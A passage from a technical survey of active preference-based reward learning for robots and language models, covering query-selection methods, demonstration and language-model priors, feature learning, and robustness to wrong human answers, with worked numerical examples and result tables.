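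Results with comparisons were less impressive. On the driving problem from the 2017 study by Sadigh and colleagues, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard control problems, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average. It was clearly better on a hopping robot, about the same on a two-legged walker and worse than random on a running "cheetah". It also took about 80 hours to run instead of 20, because it had to train three candidate policies alongside the main one.

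*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one acquisition function to learn the reward from demonstrations and another to learn the policy. In gridworlds, each did at least as well as earlier methods at its own goal. The one for the policy also has a regret bound.

### Choosing what counts as equivalent

Sometimes the designer wants more than one good policy. A reward model may have to rank many behaviours, or work on a different robot. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply an alignment metric, f(w, w′), which is high when the reward functions with weights w and w′ are similar in the ways that matter. The learner chooses the question that maximises

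Σ_answers E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(answer)

The average is over pairs of weight vectors drawn independently from the learner's current distribution. The score is the expected similarity of two reward functions drawn after the person answers, so it is high when the remaining candidates are similar in the ways that matter. Since the formula uses only the current distribution, the learner doesn't have to sample from a new posterior for every possible question.

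The four candidate vectors from the earlier comparison of acquisition functions show how this approach differs from information gain. Suppose w₁ and w₂ lead the robot to keep the cup far from the laptop, and w₃ and w₄ lead it to keep far from the person. Within each group, the vectors disagree only about 60-degree and 90-degree tilts. Let the similarity f be 1 if two vectors lead to the same movement and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5 before the robot asks any questions.

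| Pair | What the answer distinguishes | Information gain (bits) | Expected similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | w₁ and w₂ from w₃ and w₄ | 0.71 | 0.905 |
| F | w₁ and w₃ from w₂ and w₄ | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Information gain is the same for both pairs, but F does nothing to settle where the cup should go.

Ellis and colleagues try three metrics. One checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of questions. Another, EPIC distance, ignores certain differences between reward functions that can't affect the best policy. The third converts the rewards of a fixed set of trajectories into choice probabilities and measures the distance between them:

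f(w, w′) = −‖ρ(w) − ρ(w′)‖, where ρᵢ(w) = exp R_w(ξᵢ) / Σⱼ exp R_w(ξⱼ)

Here ξᵢ is the i-th trajectory in the set. The set can come from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different environment.

They tested this kind of transfer in three settings:

- **Synthetic data:** The reward had 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the target environment.
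- **Feeding a patient:** The learner asked about one model of robot arm, a Sawyer, and applied the reward to another, a Jaco.
- **Writing quality:** The questions compared comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, and the target was a philosophy forum.

Their methods beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The researchers simulated the answers in every case, including for the Reddit comments, where they generated 50 random opinions about good writing. They also measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, not how well a robot behaved when it used the reward.

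Ellis and colleagues also discuss an earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith called maximum regret. It selects two plausible sets of weights for which the best trajectory under each would lose a lot of reward under the other, and the person compares those two trajectories. For the weights in the EVOI example, the combined loss is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. If the same trajectory is best under both sets, the loss is zero. The rule requires a way to find the best trajectory for any reward, which can take a lot of computation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes a similar view to Ellis and colleagues, defining the information in an answer relative to the reward's intended use.

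### Questions about recent behaviour

All of these calculations take a lot of computation with a neural network. Deep reinforcement learning allows a simpler method, because the system is already practising the task and its recent behaviour shows where an accurate reward would help it now.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that popular methods often ignore whether an answer will help the current policy improve. They call this query-policy misalignment. In a navigation task with a budget of eight questions, both random querying and ensemble disagreement often chose clips from places the current policy rarely visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the policy improve next.

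Their method, QPA, draws its questions at random from recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It needs only one reward network because it doesn't measure disagreement. They justify it with a bound on the error in the policy's estimated value:

value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average reward error and α is the error from estimating long-term value, both measured on the states and actions the current policy visits. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to a value error of 1. The bound leaves out errors elsewhere, but it also leaves out better policies the system hasn't found yet.

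The main baseline for QPA was PEBBLE, a widely used method that chose questions by how much an ensemble of models disagreed about the answer. The answers were simulated using each task's true reward. The last column shows the result of training on that reward directly.

| Task | Questions | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
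| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Each result is an average of five runs. On four-legged walking, the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods, larger than the difference between their averages. With 5,000 questions instead of 10,000, neither method learned to make the humanoid stand.

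The table overstates the effect of choosing better questions, because QPA also trained the policy more often on recent experience and cut each answered pair into 20 shorter ones. But when the researchers added only QPA's rule for choosing questions to PEBBLE, PEBBLE did considerably better on all three tasks they tried. QPA also beat PEBBLE on cheetah running with 100 real answers from the researchers.

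QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the system's whole history. On four-legged running, it also performed worse when it used the last 50 trajectories, although a very small set of recent trajectories can contain too many similar clips.

### DUO and later methods

QPA treats all recent trajectories alike and ignores older ones, even if the current policy would still behave that way. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, instead measure how likely each trajectory is under the current policy π:

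O(trajectory) = Σ log π(action | state)

DUO stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy". The method works as follows:

1. Calculate O for every stored trajectory and convert it to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. Sample trajectories in proportion to this score, giving those below the average no chance of selection.
2. Cut the sampled trajectories into clips, pair them at random and discard pairs on which all the reward networks predict the same winner.
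3. Keep the pairs with the widest range of predicted probabilities.
4. Group these pairs by the predicted reward difference at each time step, and ask about the one closest to the centre of each group.

The range can distinguish between pairs that vote counting scores the same. The two three-to-two splits in the earlier ensemble example have ranges of 0.05 and 0.90, so DUO would strongly prefer the second pair. The range also works with only a few networks, and DUO normally uses three.

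Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods, including QPA and PEBBLE. Question budgets ranged from 200 for two-legged walking to 10,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. DUO did best on most of the seven tasks and was slightly behind QPA on cheetah running. All methods reached similar success at opening a door, but DUO used about 2,760 questions while the others used nearly their full budget. The paper gives that budget as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, so the saving was about 31% or 45%, depending on which figure is correct.

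DUO also spread its questions over a longer part of training, which could have helped by itself. When the researchers gave the competing methods a similar schedule on four-legged walking, those methods improved but still did worse than DUO. DUO did slightly worse than QPA when the simulated teacher sometimes gave wrong answers.

In a small test, a four-legged robot learned to stand and wave a hind leg from 150 answers given by a real person. It succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the robot trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. However, the person already knew the task, and ten evaluations of one trained robot are much weaker evidence than ten separate training runs.

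More recent methods also try to improve the behaviour shown in the questions. *SENIOR* (2025) encourages the system to explore states that people seem to prefer but it has rarely visited, so later questions can show more relevant clips. *UBP2* (2026) also explores where it is uncertain and learns both the reward and a model of the environment from scratch.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, work with recorded data, where the system can't practise and has no new behaviour to ask about. They train several value functions, Vᵢ, which estimate long-term reward, and choose the pair of trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximises

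|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

If one model values the two trajectories at 5 and 3 and another values them at 2 and 4, the score is 4. If the second model instead values them at 2 and 0, the score is zero because both models rate τ₁ higher by the same margin. OPRIDE did well on simulated manipulation tasks with as few as ten questions, close to what a home user might tolerate. But the score can also be high when both models rate the same trajectory higher by very different margins, so some of OPRIDE's questions may still leave the choice unchanged.

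### When the environment changes

A learner that queries the human only about useful behaviour may be left with a reward that is wrong everywhere else. Suppose someone puts up a low shelf and the coffee arm can no longer get past without tipping the cup. Whether a 90-degree tilt is worse than a 60-degree tilt now matters, but the learner never queried that comparison because the arm had always been able to keep the cup level.

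Lindner and colleagues accept this objection. Their method is designed to find a good policy in one environment, and they warn that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that works in others. The corridor results support the concern, since better behaviour didn't require a reward that was more accurate overall. Hu and colleagues also found that progress stalled on some tasks once the questions stopped, perhaps because the policy had moved beyond the behaviour the questions covered.

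For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that methods that home in on the best responses were worse than random for building preference datasets. These methods found good responses, but the responses were too similar in quality for other models to learn much from comparing them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) instead uses an adjustable parameter to balance comparisons between strong responses against the most uncertain comparisons.

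QPA's worse performance with queries about older behaviour doesn't answer the objection, because the environment stayed the same. The transfer tests by Ellis and colleagues are more relevant. In a new environment, choosing queries by information gain, which aims to learn every weight, did worse than asking about the differences that mattered there. With a limited number of queries, trying to learn everything can leave the learner knowing too little about what it will need.

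However, those tests assumed that the designer already had examples from the new environment. Someone setting up a coffee robot might have only a rough idea of how the kitchen will change. They could define f as the share of likely layouts in which two reward functions lead to the same movement. If a low shelf appears in one layout out of ten, w₁ and w₂ have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, as do w₃ and w₄. Pair F, the question about tilt, then raises the expected similarity by 0.02, compared with 0.38 for pair B, the question about where the cup should go, so pair B still comes first. If nobody thinks of the shelf, the tilt question still doesn't raise the expected similarity at all.

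## Narrowing the space before asking

A learner that picks good questions may still start from a prior that treats a preference for spilled coffee as being as likely as any other. One careful demonstration or a sentence of instructions would make that preference very unlikely before the first query, so the learner could use its queries to resolve what is still in doubt.

### Demonstrations as a prior

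DemPref, by Palan and colleagues, is based on the observation that active learners usually take a long time to find the rough region that contains the right weights, then refine their estimate quickly. This fits the earlier point that choosing between questions helps little at the start. A demonstration is a good way to find that region, but it's imprecise, especially if the person struggles with the controls.

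DemPref has two stages:

1. The person steers the robot through the task, and the learner turns the demonstrations into a prior over weights of length one or less: prior(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w · Φ). Here Φ is the sum of the demonstrations' features, and β_D sets how reliable the person is as a demonstrator.
2. The learner asks preference queries as usual, starting from this prior.

Suppose someone steers the coffee arm along a path whose features differ from a typical path's by (0.2, 0.2, −0.4), so it stays a little farther from the laptop and the person and keeps the cup much more level. With β_D = 5, this demonstration makes the weights (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) 81 times as plausible as their opposite, but only twice as plausible as the similar weights (0.2, 0.9, −0.2). Choosing trajectory A over B instead gives ratios of 2.7 and 3.3. The demonstration is therefore much better at ruling out the opposite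 weights, but the comparison is better at separating the two similar sets.

The example measures features relative to a typical path because DemPref's formula omits a normalising constant that depends on w. Without that constant, the prior always points towards Φ. On the original scale from 0 to 1, a demonstration with a tilt of only 0.1 would push the tilt weight slightly above zero, as if the person liked tipping the cup. An implementation should centre the features or calculate the constant.

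Palan and colleagues tested the first stage on simulated driving, a lunar lander and a reaching robot arm. With one demonstration, ten questions brought the learner as close to the true weights as 30, 35 and 20 questions, respectively, did without a demonstration. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the lander, but for driving they helped only early on. For the arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. The researchers attribute the arm result to poorer demonstrations, since the arm was harder to steer. The formula also treats demonstrations as independent, so three with the same flaw count as three pieces of evidence that the person wanted the flawed behaviour.

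The learner can also keep using the demonstration in the second stage. The first query shows it alongside two new trajectories, the person ranks all three, and the winner is carried into the next query, so at least one option is always fairly sensible. When the demonstration was poor, ten of these queries did as well as about 20 ordinary ones for the lander and far more than 25 for driving. The benefit was smaller when the demonstration was good. Some of the benefit may come from the ranking, which can provide up to 2.6 bits per query, compared with one bit for an ordinary query.

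In the user study, 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that combined a single demonstration with 15 questions. They judged the combined system's robot better at the task and preferred training with that system, but didn't find it easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The robot trained only on demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it didn't try at all when the block was closer than in training. The study didn't test questions without a demonstration, so the evidence that DemPref saves questions comes from simulation.

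*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents a proof that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as asking questions first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can adapt its questions to a demonstration it already has. The argument is sound for a single question. With several, it assumes that the greedy sequence chosen after the demonstration is at least as informative as the one chosen before it, but a greedy sequence can be less informative than an alternative, as the earlier example with pairs B, E and F showed. Collecting demonstrations first is still sensible in practice.

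### Correcting a misleading prior

Someone steering the coffee arm may watch the laptop and forget about the person at the table. DemPref would treat the resulting near misses as evidence that it's fine for the robot to come close to the person. The learner then has to use its first questions to correct this.

Merker and colleagues avoid this by sorting the features into three groups before asking anything:

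- **Well taught:** the demonstrations handle the feature reliably.
- **Underspecified:** the feature matters for the task, but the demonstrator paid it little attention.
- **Irrelevant:** the feature has no bearing on the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table.

A variance-based test from the group's earlier work finds the underspecified features in the demonstrations. The language model GPT-5.2 identifies the irrelevant ones by majority vote over ten separate judgments of each feature.

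The learner then fits a Gaussian to samples from the posterior given the demonstrations, and edits the Gaussian one block at a time. Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision means a confident belief.

| Group | Mean of the weights | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the prior is flat |
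| Irrelevant | 0 | Share of "irrelevant" votes × median precision of the well-taught weights |

Suppose the demonstrations put the laptop weight at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a precision of 100. If the laptop is the only well-taught feature and nine of ten votes mark the apple as irrelevant, the apple's weight gets a mean of zero and a precision of 90, or a standard deviation of about 0.105. The weight for distance to the person can take any value that keeps the length of w at or below one. Selecting pairs by information gain then favours those that differ in distance to the person, because that weight is the most uncertain.

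The robot also explains each query by naming the underspecified feature and asking the person to focus on it. The learner changes its answer model so that only this feature affects the predicted choice. For trajectories A and B, a person with weights (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) who considers every feature picks A 73% of the time. If they consider only the robot's distance from them, they pick A 18% of the time, because B keeps farther away. The answer now depends on a single weight, but only if the person follows the instruction. Someone who ignores it and picks A for its level cup will teach the robot that they like it to come close.

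Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task with four relevant features, including height above the table, and four irrelevant objects. A second task involved carrying a utensil past a stove. The simulated demonstrator neglected one or two relevant features, in 20 combinations. The score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learner rated highest. The standard method also chose questions by information gain, but it started from the uncorrected demonstrations and gave no explanations.

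On average, the corrected prior without explanations scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding the misleading beliefs. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero gave a smaller improvement. Directing questions at the underspecified features while keeping the old prior also did worse than correcting the prior. The Gaussian approximation alone hurt performance, so the corrections more than made up for that loss.

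Explanations were less reliable in simulation. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it later declined. Every answer still concerned that feature, so the learner could not learn how to weigh it against the others. As its weight grew, the cap on the length of w also forced the other weights to shrink. The robot should presumably direct the person's attention to other features once it has learned enough about the neglected one, but Merker and colleagues leave the timing to future work.

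Twelve people then tried all four combinations of prior (old or corrected) and explanations (with or without), answering 80 questions each. The corrected prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants had no significant preference for them, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature.

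The study tested only part of the method. Participants gave no demonstrations, and the researchers told them what the robot should optimize for. The researchers also gave the learner the true grouping of features, so the results don't show how well the learner works when the grouping is wrong.

The simulations included grouping errors. When the learner misclassified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded a good estimate. It then performed worse than a version that knew the true groups until answers to its queries had replaced the lost information.

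Mistaking an important feature for an irrelevant one should be harder to fix. Suppose the prior puts the tilt weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the true weight is −0.6. The prior makes the true value 90 times less plausible than zero. With β = 5, the two values would become equally plausible only after about 20 answers to questions in which the trajectories differ only in tilt, by 0.5. The learner is also less likely to ask those questions, because each is expected to provide only about 0.04 bits, compared with 0.17 bits for the same question about a weight with a flat prior over the three-dimensional unit ball.

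### Searching one line at a time

People who can't walk unaided can't demonstrate how they want an exoskeleton to walk. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, narrow the search without demonstrations by considering one line through the space at a time. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, adjusts six parameters: step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each round works as follows:

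1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait that currently looks best, and mark evenly spaced points along it.
2. Update a Gaussian process over those points and the gaits that already have feedback.
3. Sample one reward function from the Gaussian process and try the gait that it rates highest.
4. Ask the wearer whether this gait is better than the previous one. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as shorter steps.
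5. Find the new best gait and start again with a new line.

With six parameters and ten values for each, the full space contains a million gaits, and the Gaussian process would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. LineCoSpar instead models only the ten points on a random line and the gaits from earlier rounds, which total at most 68 by round 30. The line usually changes all six parameters together, and each round uses a different line, so LineCoSpar never permanently drops a parameter.

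In simulations with six parameters, LineCoSpar found good options within about 20 rounds when the simulated user also suggested changes. Six able-bodied volunteers then tried 30 gaits each, which took about an hour. Afterwards, each volunteer compared the predicted best gait with four random ones. The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers preferred it every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once.

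Beating random gaits is a fairly weak test, and the study didn't check whether random questions would have found equally good gaits. The clearest benefit is computational, since an earlier algorithm that searched the full grid was too slow to use with five or more parameters. On a three-parameter benchmark, where both could run, LineCoSpar improved faster, but it also used a different answer model.

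The volunteers' choices also show that narrowing the gaits to one style for everyone would be risky. A measure that favours dynamic stability correctly predicted all the validation choices of two volunteers, but only one in eight of another's. A measure that favours static stability predicted all of that person's choices.

### Learning the features themselves

All these methods need someone to list the features or parameters first. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated robot arm. The raw description of each trajectory contains 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cares about only four features. The learner has to find a short description that keeps those four.

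Bobu and colleagues do this with similarity queries. A person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Two movements may look quite different but both keep the cup near the table and far from the laptop, so someone who cares about those features should pair them. The learner trains a network φ that turns each trajectory into six numbers, placing similar trajectories close together. For a similar pair P₁ and P₂ and an odd one out N, it minimises

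max(‖φ(P₁) − φ(P₂)‖² − ‖φ(P₁) − φ(N)‖² + α, 0)

plus the same expression with P₁ and P₂ swapped. The loss reaches zero once N is farther from both than they are from each other, by at least the margin α. The learner then fits a reward to the network's six outputs, using ordinary preference queries.

Similarity answers don't depend on what the person wants in a particular task. Someone might want a full mug kept away from the laptop but an espresso cup placed close to it to save space, and distance to the laptop matters in both cases. The same network can therefore be used for different tasks and users.

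However, the network needs many similarity answers to train. In the robot-arm simulation, 100 weren't enough for it to beat a network with random weights, even when the researchers added another form of pre-training. With 1,000, it beat all the alternatives. The triplets were random, so choosing them actively might reduce the number of answers needed.

In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity queries to train a shared network, then answered 100 preference queries. The shared network was about twice as good as a random one at recovering the two features in the task, and it led to better predictions of people's preferences. It also worked for people whose similarity answers were not used in training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and some participants found it hard to judge similarity when both features changed.

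A poor representation can be worse than none. Bobu and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on preference answers often did worse than random ones, perhaps because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with the reward in training.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reuse whole reward models instead. A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer questions to learn about doors. They pre-train a reward network on earlier tasks with an algorithm called MAML, which looks for starting weights ψ that adapt well to each task:

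ψ ← ψ − η ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of answers from task i, L measures how badly the network predicts them, and α and η set the step sizes. The expression inside the outer L is the network after a short adaptation to task i, so the update improves how well the network predicts answers after adapting. On a new task, the system restarts from ψ after every batch of answers and adapts to all the answers so far.

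After pre-training on ten simulated manipulation tasks, the system learned six new ones with a twentieth of the questions PEBBLE had used. It succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. But PEBBLE and similar methods had needed up to 50,000 simulated answers per task, and a twentieth of that is still 2,500. This count also excludes the pre-training answers, which the researchers generated from the earlier tasks' known rewards. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement helped on some tasks and made no difference on others, so most of the reduction probably came from pre-training.

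The reduction made it practical to use real human answers on a few simpler tasks. The pre-trained system learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely with the same number of answers. PEBBLE did better than expected at closing a door, by slamming the arm into the door. The pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Most owners would probably prefer this, but it made the task harder to learn. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better if the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

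### Priors from language models

It's often easier to tell a robot what you want than to show it. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, give a person's instructions to a language model, which proposes a weight for each of a list of named concepts. In their route-planning test, the ten concepts included speed, safety and scenery. The system asks the language model several times and uses the proposed weights to build a prior:

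prior(w) ∝ exp(−β_L × average distance from w to the proposed weights)

The person's preference answers then update this prior in the usual way. If the person also explains an answer in words, the language model can revise its proposals.

Mahmud and colleagues tested this on route planning and simulated housework, with simulated people. To isolate the effect of language, they first chose the questions at random. After five answers in the housework test, a baseline without a language model predicted 82% of preferences correctly. Accuracy rose to 92% with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and to 87% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 83%, but the gap between the robot's behaviour and the best possible was nearly three times the baseline's, because the model had proposed badly wrong weights for some instructions. These are all 2024 models, and current ones would presumably make fewer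 such mistakes.

In route planning, the baseline's accuracy approached MAPLE's as the number of answers grew, so the instructions helped most early on. The direction of MAPLE's estimated weights hardly changed during the questioning. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that language alone was almost enough to find the right direction. The lack of change could also mean that the answers would do little to correct a wrong direction.

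MAPLE also uses a language model to choose questions. It ranks the pairs with an acquisition function, then goes down the list until the language model finds one that the person should be able to answer, based on their earlier comments about difficulty. In route planning, people could answer 64% of random questions but only 43% of the top-ranked ones. The language model's filter raised this to 58% and made MAPLE's predictions of preferences more accurate.

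The acquisition function explains the drop. It scores a pair by

E[1 − max(p(w), 1 − p(w))]

which is the average chance that the person picks the option they like less. In the earlier example with four pairs, the useless pair A scores 0.5 and the other three score 0.05. The language model was therefore partly repairing a problem that information gain avoids. MAPLE can use other acquisition functions, so combining it with information gain would be an obvious next test.

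### Mistakes that more questions can't fix

Under Bayes' rule, a reward function with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the person answers. Mahmud and colleagues also tried a version of MAPLE in which the language model gives a minimum and maximum for each weight and the prior excludes all values outside that range. If the model limits the tilt weight to between −0.3 and 0 when the true value is −0.6, no number of answers can recover it. This version did worse than the smoother prior on both tests.

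Leaving out a feature altogether has the same effect. Suppose noise isn't on the coffee robot's list, and two paths are identical except that the motors are louder on one. The learner represents both as the same trajectory, so it gains nothing by asking about them. If louder paths also tend to stay farther from the laptop, the learner may mistake a preference for quiet for a preference for keeping the cup close to the laptop. This helps explain why missing features did more harm than extra ones in the exoskeleton simulations described earlier.

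A fixed representation carries the same risk, because preference queries can't restore a distinction that the network has lost. PreferenceEKF in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also imposes a fixed restriction, since answers can change the network only along directions in its subspace.

DemPref, Merker and colleagues' corrected prior, and MAPLE's smoother prior make some weights unlikely without ruling them out, so enough answers can correct a mistake. LineCoSpar can return to any combination of its six parameters, and Hejna and Sadigh's reward network can still adapt to new answers. But none of these methods helps if the original list of features or parameters, or the data fed to the network, leaves out what the person cares about.

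Few of these methods can detect such an omission. Merker and colleagues' test can reveal that a demonstrator neglected a listed feature, but not that the list is incomplete, and the grouping doesn't change as answers arrive. They mention earlier methods that flag behaviour none of the robot's possible rewards can explain well. MAPLE's weights have readable names, so someone inspecting them could notice that noise is missing. A spoken explanation such as "that one's too loud" could also reveal it. However, Mahmud and colleagues leave missing concepts for future work and haven't tested either check with real people.

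DemPref, LineCoSpar and the pre-trained reward models have no built-in check for a missing feature. Testing their predictions on new comparisons can at least show that something is wrong. In the exoskeleton study, one volunteer rejected the predicted best gait three times out of four. This suggested a problem, but the comparisons couldn't show whether the cause was a missing parameter, a bad estimate or a change of mind.

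A more direct check is to reserve a few questions for pairs that the model scores as tied and repeat them later. Someone with no preference would choose the same trajectory in five out of five trials only about 6% of the time, provided they don't remember their earlier answers. If they keep choosing the quieter path, for example, the robot can ask which feature made the difference.

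## Asking questions people can answer, and knowing when to stop

An informative question is useless if the person can't answer it. In the earlier example from Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal led a plate-fetching robot to ask a person to compare speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 would split the range from 0 to 10 just as evenly, and volume removal gives both questions the same score.

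Suppose the person's reward falls by one for each metre per second away from their favourite speed, and β = 1. The reward gap between 4.9 and 5.1 is then at most 0.2, so even someone who likes slow movements picks 4.9 only 55% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.007 bits. Between 2.5 and 7.5 the gap can be as large as 5, and the answer provides about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Someone who never made mistakes would provide a full bit in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from human error.

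### Too many differences at once

Two trajectories can also be hard to compare because they differ in too many ways. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here’s What I’ve Learned*, had people teach a robot arm tasks such as stacking dishes. Some participants didn't know how to choose between a movement that stacked the dishes correctly but carried them at the wrong height and one that carried them at the right height but didn't stack them. The researchers had expected people to go by whichever mattered more to them. A participant in Bıyık and colleagues' DemPref user study had a similar complaint and wanted the robot to point out differences such as which trajectory avoided collisions better.

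The Bradley-Terry model uses only the total reward gap, so it misses this difficulty. It predicts that people will answer equally reliably whether a gap of 0.2 comes from one feature or from eight features whose effects partly cancel. Choosing questions by information gain relies on that prediction, so it can select ones that need more attention than most people will give them.

One remedy is to subtract a cost from the information gain. In their 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues try

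c(query) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

where ε is a fixed charge per question. Coffee trajectories A and B differ by 0.5 in all three features, so comparing them costs ε. A pair that differs by 0.5 in laptop distance alone costs 0.5 less, so the learner prefers it unless the first question provides at least half a bit more. But, as with Merker and colleagues' explanations, questions about a single feature don't show how someone weighs it against the others.

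### Which questions people found easier

The same study counted how often simulated people picked the trajectory with the lower reward. In half the tests they had to choose one, and in the other half they could also answer "about equal".

| Average number of wrong answers | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, with "about equal" | Information gain, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
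| Simple linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Information gain led to fewer mistakes on every task, especially in the early questions. Learning was also faster with information gain for both answer formats. Learning was measured by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior.

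The "about equal" option cut mistakes by more than half in every case. The learner models it with a parameter δ, the smallest reward difference the person can notice:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − reward gap))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

With δ = 1, the person says two identical trajectories are "about equal" 46% of the time. This falls to 10% when the trajectories' rewards differ by 3. The simulated people gave this answer between 6 and 11 times on average. These answers suggest that the two rewards are close, and when Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, learning slowed on three of the four tasks. Offering the "about equal" option also helped when the learner didn't know δ and had to estimate it.

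Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 about a real Fetch robot reaching with its arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy it was to choose. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs of trajectories they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing.

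Participants preferred the driving and tossing behaviours learned through information gain. The researchers skipped this comparison on the Fetch robot because finding its best movement took too much computation, so the Fetch results show only that the questions were easier. All participants had ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, which someone setting up a robot at home probably wouldn't do.

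Information-gain questions can still be hard to answer. In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, these questions drew more "I don't know" answers as learning progressed, while random questions stayed fairly easy. Bıyık and colleagues had found slightly fewer wrong answers with information gain than with random questions. The two results may be compatible, because once the learner has a rough estimate of what someone wants, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about close trade-offs, which are hard for the person too.

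### What one wrong answer does

People also sometimes get easy questions wrong, and the damage depends on how reliable the learner assumes their answers are. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to the weights (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.9, −0.2). The first set is correct, but the person mistakenly presses B instead of A.

| What the learner assumes about the person | Probability of the true weights after the mistake |
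|---|---|
| β = 5 | 26% |
| β = 20, plus a 10% chance that the answer is random | 6.6% |
| β = 20 | 1.8% |
| Never makes mistakes | 0% |

With β = 20, one correct answer to the same question would raise the probability of the true weights back to 73%. But an active learner may never ask it again, because the mistake has reduced the question's information gain from 0.91 bits to 0.10. If the probability of the true weights had fallen to 0%, no later answer could raise it.

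Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, address the last case. Some methods keep a set of possible reward functions, called the hypothesis space, and discard every function that contradicts an answer. A single false answer then removes the true reward permanently. Their method judges answers in batches instead:

1. Find 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far.
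2. Ask about ten pairs, each of which splits the networks at least five to eleven.
3. Give each candidate reward function one vote for every answer it agrees with.
4. Keep the candidates with at least (1 − γ) × 10 votes, where γ is the largest share of answers that the designer expects to be wrong.

With γ = 20%, a candidate needs eight votes, so the true reward survives two false answers in a batch.

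Xie and colleagues compared this with the reward-learning method from PEBBLE. They simulated the answers and flipped a random selection of them in each batch. The last column shows the score when the robot plans with the true reward.

| Task and method | 0% false | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, PEBBLE | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | 149 |
| Swinging up a pole, batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
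| Two-legged walking, PEBBLE | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | 473 |
| Two-legged walking, batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
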